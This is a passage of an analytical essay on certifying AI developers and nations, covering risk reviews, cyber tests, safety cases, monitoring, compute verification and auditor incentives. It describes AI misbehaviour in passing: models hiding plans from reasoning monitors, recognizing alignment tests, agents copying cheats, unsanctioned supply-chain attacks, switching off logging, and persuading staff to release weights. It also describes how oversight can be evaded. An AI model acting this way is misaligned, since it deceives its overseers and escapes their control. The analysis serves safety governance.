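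Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the review for METR, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

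Whether METR's findings would have justified a certificate depends on what the certificate stated.

| Possible statement | Whether METR's findings support it |
|---|---|
| The risk from the models of July 15 was low. | Yes, as a best guess |
| Anthropic has ruled out dangerous misalignment in those models. | No |
| Anthropic would notice if the risk became higher. | No |
| The risk from Anthropic's current models is low. | No, because METR published its review 97 days after the date that the report covers |

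An honest assessor could have signed only the certificate in the top row, which is the least useful as an incentive for safety. Anthropic would have earned it because its models weren't yet able to do great harm, which requires no effort from a safety team. A careless developer with a slightly weaker model would deserve it too.

Other disclosures in the August report would have made an assessor more cautious. Mowshowitz lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including that agents with access to sensitive resources had run unmonitored and unrestricted in one case, and that Anthropic's training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading. A model that learns to write reasoning that graders like may stop revealing its plans there, and monitors that read the reasoning would then miss them.

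More access would have helped, but might not have settled the matter. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a large amount of confidential material about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic then redacted had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were still significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Under a standard that required a yes-or-no answer, METR would have had to guess.

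### From no successes to all of them

A statement about "current models" can become false within months. Claude Mythos Preview first defeated the network in The Last Ones, which was small and weakly defended, in April 2026. That month, an assessor could have truthfully reported that no model had broken into the institute's test networks except by a route the designers had planted.

The AI Security Institute then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, built with the security firm SpecterOps. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes stronger security controls and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. By the reasoning behind the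 3/*n* bound, 12 successes out of 12 give 95 percent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is above 78 percent. The model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary customer can do with the models.

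Other tests showed a less dramatic change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, so an assessor who looked only at that category would have seen no progress.

Unlike a certificate for one exact model, a certificate for a developer's security can become false when a better model appears, even if the developer changes nothing. If a two-month, $1 million attempt by professional attackers to steal the weights from Tarn's network failed in January, that was good evidence of its security against the attackers of that time. By December, a criminal could have the help of a much better model, and Tarn's certificate would be based on an outdated threat.

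The speed of change is hard to predict. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute cut this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then exceeded that trend too. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length would grow almost sixfold during a one-year certificate and more than double between consecutive six-monthly reports under the FRONTIER Act.

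An assessor also can't assume that a developer's next model will behave at least as well as its last. In September, the AI Security Institute found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others will install, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

### A group of certified agents

Many companies now run AI agents in teams, and an agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a team. If it sees a teammate get credit for a task by cheating, for example, it may start to cheat too.

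A certificate for one agent could badly mislead a customer who runs many copies of it. Suppose an assessor certifies an agent that cheats in 1 percent of tasks when alone. The agent would also copy a teammate's successful cheat nine times out of ten, but testing it alone can't reveal that. A customer runs 100 copies and expects about one to cheat. The chance that at least one copy cheats on its own is 63 percent, and if all the others see it succeed, about 90 copies will end up cheating. The average would therefore be about 57 copies. Cheating would usually spread more slowly, since agents rarely see everything their teammates do and somebody may catch the cheat.

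An assessor could test a team instead of a single agent, but the certificate would have to specify how many agents the team has, which models they use, what each agent can see of the others' work, and who checks the results. A customer who adds ten agents, or one from another company, has a team that nobody has tested. With 20 kinds of agent on the market, there are also 15,504 possible teams of five different kinds.

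### Safety cases

Researchers have proposed several remedies for these problems, including the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British offshore oil industry has had to write safety cases since an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case can combine weak test results with other evidence, such as limits on what a model can access. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early example for AI, and the August 2026 report is a longer one.

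A safety case helps an assessor see where they disagree with the developer. METR could accept Anthropic's argument about ability while doubting the arguments about alignment and monitoring. A reader given only a list of test scores might not have realized that the conclusion depended so heavily on one part of the argument.

But a safety case can make weak evidence look strong. Anthropic supports its claim that unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It judges that each argument alone makes misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether the four together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are.

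Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and a safety case offers four arguments, each providing evidence three times as likely to appear if the model is safe than if it is misaligned. If the arguments are independent, together they reduce the chance of misalignment to about 0.14 percent. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, for example that past and present models did not recognize when their alignment was being tested, they may provide no more evidence than one argument. The chance would then be about 3.6 percent, or 26 times higher. An assessor could not tell from the structure of the safety case which of these estimates is right.

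People who write safety cases also tend to assume the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed recently. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared and checked the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, so they had much better grounds for assuming it was safe than anyone has for a newly trained model.

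### Monitoring after release

Another remedy is to monitor a model after people start using it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that aviation and pharmaceuticals have long had compulsory reporting of accidents and side effects, whereas such reporting is only beginning in AI. Monitoring partly solves the problem of rare failures, because a day of real use provides more data than any test, and that data reflects how people actually use the model.

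Rare failures are hard to find. If a model is used a billion times a day and fails 1,000 times, a monitor that catches 60 percent of failures but also flags 0.1 percent of harmless uses will flag 600 failures and about a million harmless uses each day. Only about one flag in 1,700 is real. Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched 481 million transcripts for further break-ins. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, far too many for people to read, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The reassuring result therefore depends on one Claude model's judgment of what other Claude models did.

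Monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk for that period. A certificate issued in the first month and based on those filters would have been wrong for almost a year without the developer or the assessor knowing.

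Monitoring has a more basic limit for catastrophes. It can detect smaller incidents that may precede one, such as an agent trying to switch off its logging, but it cannot give warning if the catastrophe is the first sign of trouble.

### Certificates that lapse

Assessors could write into the certificate that their findings expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that assessors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions fails. They would combine periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after a new release or serious incident and automated checks of things that change daily.

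In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope, as METR noted in its review. A certificate could cover small updates in the same way, so that a developer would need a new assessment only for a model outside the scope. But the developer would have an incentive to define the scope broadly and to decide that each new model falls inside it.

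If Tarn's certificate lapses whenever it changes the model's weights, tools or filters, the certificate may rarely be valid. If Tarn makes such a change every six weeks on average, at irregular intervals, and an assessment takes eight weeks, only 26 percent of assessments would finish before the next change. A two-week assessment would raise that figure to 72 percent, but it would be too short to learn much about a frontier model. Tarn could also delay updates, including security fixes, to keep its certificate.

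Assessing the company at regular intervals avoids some of this. In its June 2026 progress report, METR called periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than a one-off assessment when a model comes out. The assessor would judge whether Tarn has a sound procedure for approving changes, without approving each one. Customers would get a certificate that stays valid for longer, though they would learn less from it about the model they are using today.

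Conditions also work only if somebody can tell when they fail. An assessor can automatically detect a change in a model's statistical signature, but nobody can automatically detect that the model has begun to recognize a test or that a criminal has found a new way around a filter. Some findings will depend on assumptions that nobody thought to write down. For example, the designers of Zero Energy could list every security control they had installed, but not the flaws that GPT-6 Astra would find in them.

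### What mathematics can prove

A mathematical proof doesn't expire or depend on a sample, so some researchers want to replace tests with proofs. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), developers would need a mathematical model of the world the AI system acts in, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that world.

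Researchers have done this for small systems. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of experimental neural networks that advise drones on how to avoid collisions. For example, they proved that a network would never give certain advice when another aircraft was in a certain position. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took five numbers as input, including the other aircraft's distance and speed.

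A frontier model with a trillion weights is tens of millions of times larger than those networks, but size may not remain the main obstacle, because AI agents can now write very long computer-checked proofs in weeks. Stating what to prove is harder. "Never advise a left turn if the intruder is close on the left" is a condition on a few numbers, whereas "Never help anyone make a nerve agent" would need a mathematical definition that separates help from harmless chemistry in every language, including help spread over 50 innocent-looking questions from different accounts. If the definition misses a case, the proof can be correct and the model can still provide the help.

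Proofs are more promising for the ordinary software around a model. A developer might prove that an agent's program can't reach the internet except through one gateway, or that large files can't leave the machines holding the weights without a person's approval. Engineers have proved comparable properties of seL4, a small operating system core that keeps programs on the same computer apart. An assessor could check such a proof by running a program, without trusting the developer's account of it.

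The gateway's proof would still depend on assumptions about the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let programs read memory they should not have been able to access. Computers running seL4 on those processors needed a workaround, even though nobody had found a mistake in seL4's proofs. The gateway's proof would not cover the staff either, so an agent could persuade an engineer to approve a transfer of the weights even if the software worked exactly as proved.

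## What can be verified about a country's AI

Before the International AI Organization (IAIO) certified a country, it would need to know whether the country has adequate rules, whether it enforces them, and whether anyone there is developing powerful AI outside them. An assessor can determine whether the rules are adequate from documents and visits, and can partly determine whether they are enforced from a sample of cases. Undeclared development is much harder to rule out, because the assessor has to find evidence that nobody will volunteer.

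### Rules and enforcement

Researchers already compare countries' AI rules using published documents, as in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). That study leaves out court decisions, but an assessor would need to read those too, since a court can interpret a licensing requirement so narrowly that it covers almost nobody. The assessor would also have to visit the regulator. A staff list and a few interviews would quickly show whether an agency with broad legal powers has only three employees and no way to test a model.

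The assessor can check enforcement by reading a random sample of case files. Suppose a regulator has handled 400 license applications and mishandled 20 of them. A sample of 60 files has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the 20. But if the only mishandled file concerns the country's largest developer, the sample has an 85 percent chance of missing it. The assessor should therefore read every file on the largest developers and sample the rest.

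Even a complete set of files covers only the cases that the regulator opened. Trager and colleagues would not let international inspectors into frontier developers, in order to protect trade secrets, so the assessor would rely mainly on the regulator's records of those companies. A regulator that had agreed to overlook a company's violations could still produce an excellent file on it. It would help if the assessor could demand further information. In *Robert Trager on International AI Governance and Cybersecurity at AI Companies*, a 2023 Future of Life Institute podcast, Trager pointed out that governments must answer such requests from the Financial Action Task Force.

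### Counting chips

A search for undeclared development usually starts with chips, because a frontier model needs thousands of them and they can't be copied the way software can. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a developer can cheat, by hiding a training run inside a known data center or by hiding the data center itself.

A chip register would make both harder. The manufacturer would give each chip an identity number, owners would report every sale, move and disposal, and inspectors would compare the register with the chips they find. New chips are fairly easy to register because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider it technically feasible to track new chips today, though they don't assess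 whether governments would agree to it.

Older chips are the main gap in verification. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips are unaccounted for. A single project with that many chips, each as fast as an Nvidia H100, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, in about three days.

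Owners can also cheat after registration by reporting a working chip as scrapped or selling it to a shell company. Inspectors would have to see the scrapped chips, and ideally destroy them.

### Looking for hidden data centers

Analysts can find a country's large data centers in satellite images without its permission, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a facility with 10,000 H100 chips fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs as much cooling equipment as a much larger building normally would. In one test, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

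A smaller data center is harder to see, but it takes longer to train a model. The table lists the outward signs alongside the time a training run would take on H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed.

| H100 chips | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | A very large cooling plant and power supply | 7 hours | 1 month |
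| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers on an oddly small building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 80 years |

The IAIO's example threshold for licensing was 10²⁴ operations. A developer could exceed that without a license in ten months, using computers in an ordinary-looking shipping container. A threshold of 10²⁶ would be much easier to enforce, because a developer trying to exceed it quickly would need a facility that satellites can usually find.

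These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. A government could put it underground or inside a factory that already has large cooling towers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from anything else. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government were actively concealing them.

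Electricity records are a second way to look for data centers, which use nearly the same amount of power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. The assessor would also depend on the power company, which may do what its government tells it. A government could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers could power 100,000 H100 chips.

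The seabed is a less promising place to hide a data center. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would not. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and technicians would often need to replug or clean a part by hand. Satellites probably couldn't detect the heat from a working site, but they could track its construction, which would require one of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships.

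The IAIO could buy images from commercial satellite companies, but it would rely on members to share what their intelligence satellites collect. Older arms treaties made this surveillance easier by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites or hide from them. But AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, examined a collection of treaties and found that all 17 such clauses came from agreements between two countries. The IAIO would have to persuade many countries to accept such clauses at once.

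### Checking declared data centers

Inspectors need no new technology to visit a data center, count the chips, compare their identity numbers with the register, and look for rooms missing from the floor plan. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as ready to use, but warns that it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous.

The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear sites 18 times a year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites the treaty as a precedent for AI. If a country had 200 declared data centers and one was breaking the rules, inspectors making 18 random visits a year would have a 9 percent chance of finding it in the first year and a 38 percent chance within five years, assuming they always recognized the violation. Cameras and seals can monitor sites between visits. AMC Insights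 found that international agencies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other directly.

Counting a data center's chips doesn't show inspectors what the chips have been used for. Baker and colleagues describe a way to check this, in which the developer declares each large training run, with its code and data, and saves copies of the model during training. The assessor repeats a randomly chosen stretch of the training on trusted computers and checks that this produces the same model. The assessor then checks whether the declared runs account for all of the data center's computing, as with Tarn's chips.

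For rented chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to report each customer's computing:

operations = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

A customer who rents 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days and uses them at 40 percent of their peak speed performs slightly more than 10²⁵ operations, enough to cross the European threshold for systemic risk. If the cloud company reports a utilization of 20 percent, the customer appears to have performed about half that many and to be well below the threshold.

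A power meter might expose an operator that understates how busy its chips are, since busy chips draw more electricity. Identifying the work from its power use is harder. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a monitor that compares a chip's electric current with recordings of declared work. The monitor worked when the recordings included everything the operator had declared. But when the recordings contained no training, it could not distinguish hidden training from declared training or from work unrelated to AI, because all three got nearly the same score. When training was added to the recordings, the monitor could not detect hidden training. That is a serious drawback, because any country with a frontier developer would have some training to declare.

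Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. But better checks on known data centers won't find hidden ones. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, but it explicitly excludes undeclared computing.

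### People who know

A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites, none of which would look unusual. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B this way would cost about $441 million under one proposed treaty. Few startups could afford this, but many governments could.

Spending on that scale leaves invoices and involves people who might talk. Investigators could look for many small chip purchases that lead back to one buyer, as they do with money laundering. If they found one site, its equipment and staff might lead them to other sites.

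Whistleblower programs need no new technology, and governments could start them almost immediately. A program's success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 200 people know about a project and each has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 87 percent. The chance falls to 18 percent with 20 people, or with 200 people who are each ten times less likely to talk, perhaps because their government imprisons those who do. Whistleblowers would need a safe way to reach the IAIO and probably a new country to live in.

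### What nuclear inspectors can weigh

People who propose international inspections for AI often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its safeguards are meant to stop countries from diverting civilian nuclear technology to military purposes, as Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. The core of the method is bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find 82, then 8 kilograms are missing, and the IAEA assumes a country could make a bomb from that amount.

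Inspectors could keep similar records of chips, but AI differs from nuclear material in several ways. The dangerous product of a training run is a file of weights, which a thief can copy without removing the original. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a weapon, but the same chip can train either a medical model or a forbidden one. Nuclear work also tends to leave traces that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces and testing the dust, while computing leaves no such traces.

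The computing needed for a dangerous AI ability can shrink every year as methods improve, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. If the computing needed halved each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in three years and about 800 in seven. Those 800 chips would fit in a building that satellites could not distinguish from a supermarket.

Even nuclear material accounting has failed to detect secret programs. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. Afterward the IAEA began to accept intelligence from governments, which it had avoided for fear that they would share it selectively. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could copy the IAEA's precautions, such as letting governments brief the director privately and keeping enough expertise to judge whether their information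 is true.

### A brake at the border

The IAIO's trade bans would cover products designed with an uncertified model, but customs officers would struggle to recognize these products. Suppose an engineer at a car parts company uses an uncertified model to improve the shape of a brake caliper. A customs officer can weigh the caliper, test the alloy and read the shipping documents, but the caliper is identical to one the engineer could have designed alone.

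Trager and colleagues mention wood as an example of a product that certifiers trace through records. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies each business that handles the wood on its way from the forest to the shop. An auditor can compare how much certified wood a sawmill bought with how much it sold. Auditors can't do this for design advice, because the same advice can be used for any number of products.

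Training records could still establish some facts about a model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that produces a signed record of a model's training, including digital fingerprints of the files. A buyer can check that neither the record nor the model has changed since. The prototype handles only fairly simple models so far. Even a perfect version couldn't prove that an engineer used only the recorded model, since the engineer could consult an uncertified model on a phone and retype its answer.

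The problem grows with the number of suppliers. If a car contains parts from 200 companies, and each has a 2 percent chance of having used an uncertified model, the chance that at least one did is 98 percent. A government that enforced the rule strictly would have to turn away almost every car. Governments would probably accept a signed declaration from each supplier instead, which would deter large companies that fear lawsuits but few others.

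The ban would work better for direct sales of AI. A government can find out whether a foreign company sells access to its model. Auditors can also look for payments to uncertified developers, though this would not detect free downloads. A country would have less reason to join if members could enforce the ban on only 40 percent of its AI-related exports. In the earlier example with ten foreign markets, if the other figures stayed the same, joining would be worthwhile only once seven markets were members, instead of four.

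### A certificate that leaves out the army

Trager and colleagues defend the IAIO's exemption for military and intelligence systems partly by arguing that companies lead the field. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the American government about $3 billion. They also argue that arms control is slow and often fails, and that experience with civilian rules could later help governments regulate military AI.

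On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, the interviewer objected that almost all of the problem would remain if the American and Chinese militaries had dangerous AI. Trager replied that civilian rules are what governments can achieve soon. That is a good reason to start with civilian AI, but it doesn't let anyone learn more about a country's military from the certificate.

The exemption also weakens the checks on civilian AI. Suppose a country has bought a million chips, and inspectors find 700,000 in civilian data centers. The government says the army has the other 300,000 and refuses to discuss them. The assessor can't tell whether that is true or whether 100,000 of them are in a secret commercial project. The government could close this gap by letting inspectors count the army's chips without seeing what they run, but many governments would consider even the number secret.

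*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out that governments often don't publish their rules for defense AI, so outsiders can't tell from documents whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. Nuclear safeguards have no comparable gap in countries without nuclear weapons, because inspections there are meant to keep material out of military hands.

A certificate with this exemption would mean that a country supervises its companies. That would be useful to a neighbor worried about an accident at a commercial developer, but the neighbor would learn almost nothing about what the army is training.

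### Whether imperfect checks deter

A government may decide against cheating even if it isn't certain to be caught. Suppose losing its certificate would cost a country $7 billion, and a secret project would be worth $1 billion. On average, the project loses money if the chance of discovery is above about 14 percent. Several weak detection methods could together provide that chance, provided that the same trick doesn't defeat them all. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

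But if the government expected the project to bring a military advantage worth $100 billion, even the certainty of being caught wouldn't deter it. How much that matters depends on how much one violation can change. On the podcast, Trager compared two nuclear agreements. Ten extra warheads hardly change the balance of power when the United States and Russia may each deploy 1,550, but ten could change it completely if every country had given up nuclear weapons. Partial verification suits the first kind of agreement. It would suit an AI rule meant to raise general standards of care, but not a ban that a single hidden training run could make worthless.

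Honest governments could also object that most of the burden would fall on them. They would pay for inspectors, reveal where their data centers are and stop projects that break the rules. A government that cheated successfully would get the same certificate and market access while keeping its secret project. Honest governments might even fail more often than cheats, because one with careless records could be unable to account for 5,000 chips it had scrapped, while a well-organized cheat would have perfect paperwork.

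This objection is a good reason not to demand large sacrifices from honest countries when the checks are weak. But it doesn't justify abandoning verification, because honest countries also benefit whenever the checks deter a project. The IAIO could also state on each certificate how large a hidden data center its assessors would probably have found, so that other governments could judge how much cheating the assessors might have missed.

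## Whether the certifiers can be trusted

An assessor who finds that a developer falls short of the standard still has to report it. If the developer chose the assessor and pays its fees, the assessor may lose a client by reporting honestly.

### Who pays the assessor

Suppose an assessor makes a profit of $1 million a year from each of three developers, and discovers a serious failing at one of them. If the assessor reports the failing, there is a 60 percent chance that the developer will replace it, and the assessor would then lose $5 million in profit over the next five years. Reporting the failing therefore costs the assessor $3 million on average. If it stays silent and somebody finds out, it loses its license and all three clients, worth $15 million over the same period. The assessor therefore makes more money on average by staying silent if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent.

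An assessor can go easy on a developer without being threatened or telling a lie, simply by not looking very hard.

Assessors often argue that their business depends on their reputation, which gives them a strong reason not to sell false certificates. Reputation deters them only if people notice the false certificates before the assessor has made its money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) calls this payment arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

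Competition can make certification companies more lenient, because their customers often want an easy pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state limited what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete.

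The AI Act has rules meant to discourage providers from shopping around for a lenient certifier. A provider that needs certification from a notified body can choose which one to use, but it can't submit the same application to two at once, and notified bodies have to tell each other about the approvals they refuse. A provider can still apply first to the body with the most lenient reputation.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

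In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Factories used to choose their own auditors and negotiate the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator that put a randomly chosen half of 473 factories under new rules.

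Under these rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-check readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). According to independent measurements, 59 percent did. A factory over the limit therefore had an almost 90 percent chance of falsely passing. If every clean factory passed, a factory over the limit would have a reason to clean up only if a pass was worth more than eight times the cost of doing so.

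The new rules made auditors 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so dishonest individuals were not the main problem.

The factories' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a factory from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of punishment because the regulator mainly penalized extreme violations. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audits.

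The experiment is the best evidence that changing who chooses and pays an assessor can make certification more honest, but it has limits as a guide for AI. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The experiment also took place under a regulator, Gujarat's, that could close a factory after a bad report. And checking an AI assessment is harder than having a second technician measure the same chimney, because two competent assessors can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe. Back-checks of AI assessments would work best on narrower questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described or whether its monitor catches planted violations as often as the first assessor reported.

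### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants in dozens of countries. It needed a notified body's approval to sell them in the EU, and in 1997 it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, for this role. TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality system and visit periodically to check that PIP followed it. After the EU moved implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine the file describing their design. The law allowed unannounced visits but didn't require them, nor did it require notified bodies to routinely test finished implants.

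PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper silicone that it made from industrial ingredients, while its files described an approved medical gel. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with notice, and employees removed the evidence beforehand. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. The purchasing records might have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made.

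Surgeons began reporting an unusual number of ruptured implants, and in March 2010 inspectors from the French health products agency discovered the industrial silicone. By then several hundred thousand women had PIP implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. PIP had gone bankrupt, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland replied that PIP had deceived it too and that its own job was to assess a quality system, not to test implants.

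One of these cases, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps needed to find out. The court left national law to decide when patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason to be suspicious. In 2020 the German court accepted, in a health insurer's case, that a notified body can in principle be liable to the people its checks are meant to protect.

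French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon found that it was in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, more than eleven years after inspectors discovered the fraud, an appeal court in Paris found that the company had been negligent.

Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland knew about the industrial silicone in PIP's implants. It did what the law routinely required and had little reason to do more for a paying client. EU rules adopted in 2017 therefore require notified bodies to visit the makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. Five years would be far too long for AI, since a developer may replace its best model several times a year, but the same kinds of checks would be useful. An assessor should arrive without warning, test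 the model that customers get, and compare the developer's account of its training with its computing records, much as TÜV Rheinland could have compared PIP's implants with the company's gel purchases.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license assessors

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license the IVOs that assess the largest developers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not only of its client, and describe its methods, staff qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and on how IVOs disclose their funding, and could consult expert panels on particular dangers before granting or revoking a license.

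A very large developer would still choose and pay its own IVO. The bill bans fees that depend on the result only for the yearly compliance audits. It leaves such fees for IVOs, whose assessments are more important, to the Under Secretary's rules. It also doesn't set a minimum contract length or stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a bad report. Developers could therefore put much the same pressure on IVOs as Gujarat's factories put on their auditors.

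The bill partly makes up for this by putting an IVO's license at risk if it stays silent about a failing it discovers. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its plan was materially misleading, it loses its independence, or its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its license if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction, and can show that the developer failed to make it.

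This rule might also produce too many warnings. An IVO that recommends 200 corrections in every report has probably protected itself against whatever goes wrong, but the developer may not know which five are urgent.

The bill does allow back-checks. The Under Secretary can order an additional assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, and can demand the unredacted report and the material behind it. If the Under Secretary gave this work to a second IVO and chose a random sample of findings to repeat, the first IVO would face a chance of discovery. In the example above, a chance above 20 percent was enough to make silence unprofitable. But the bill doesn't require a minimum number of checks, so the Under Secretary could leave this power unused.

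### Immunity from suit

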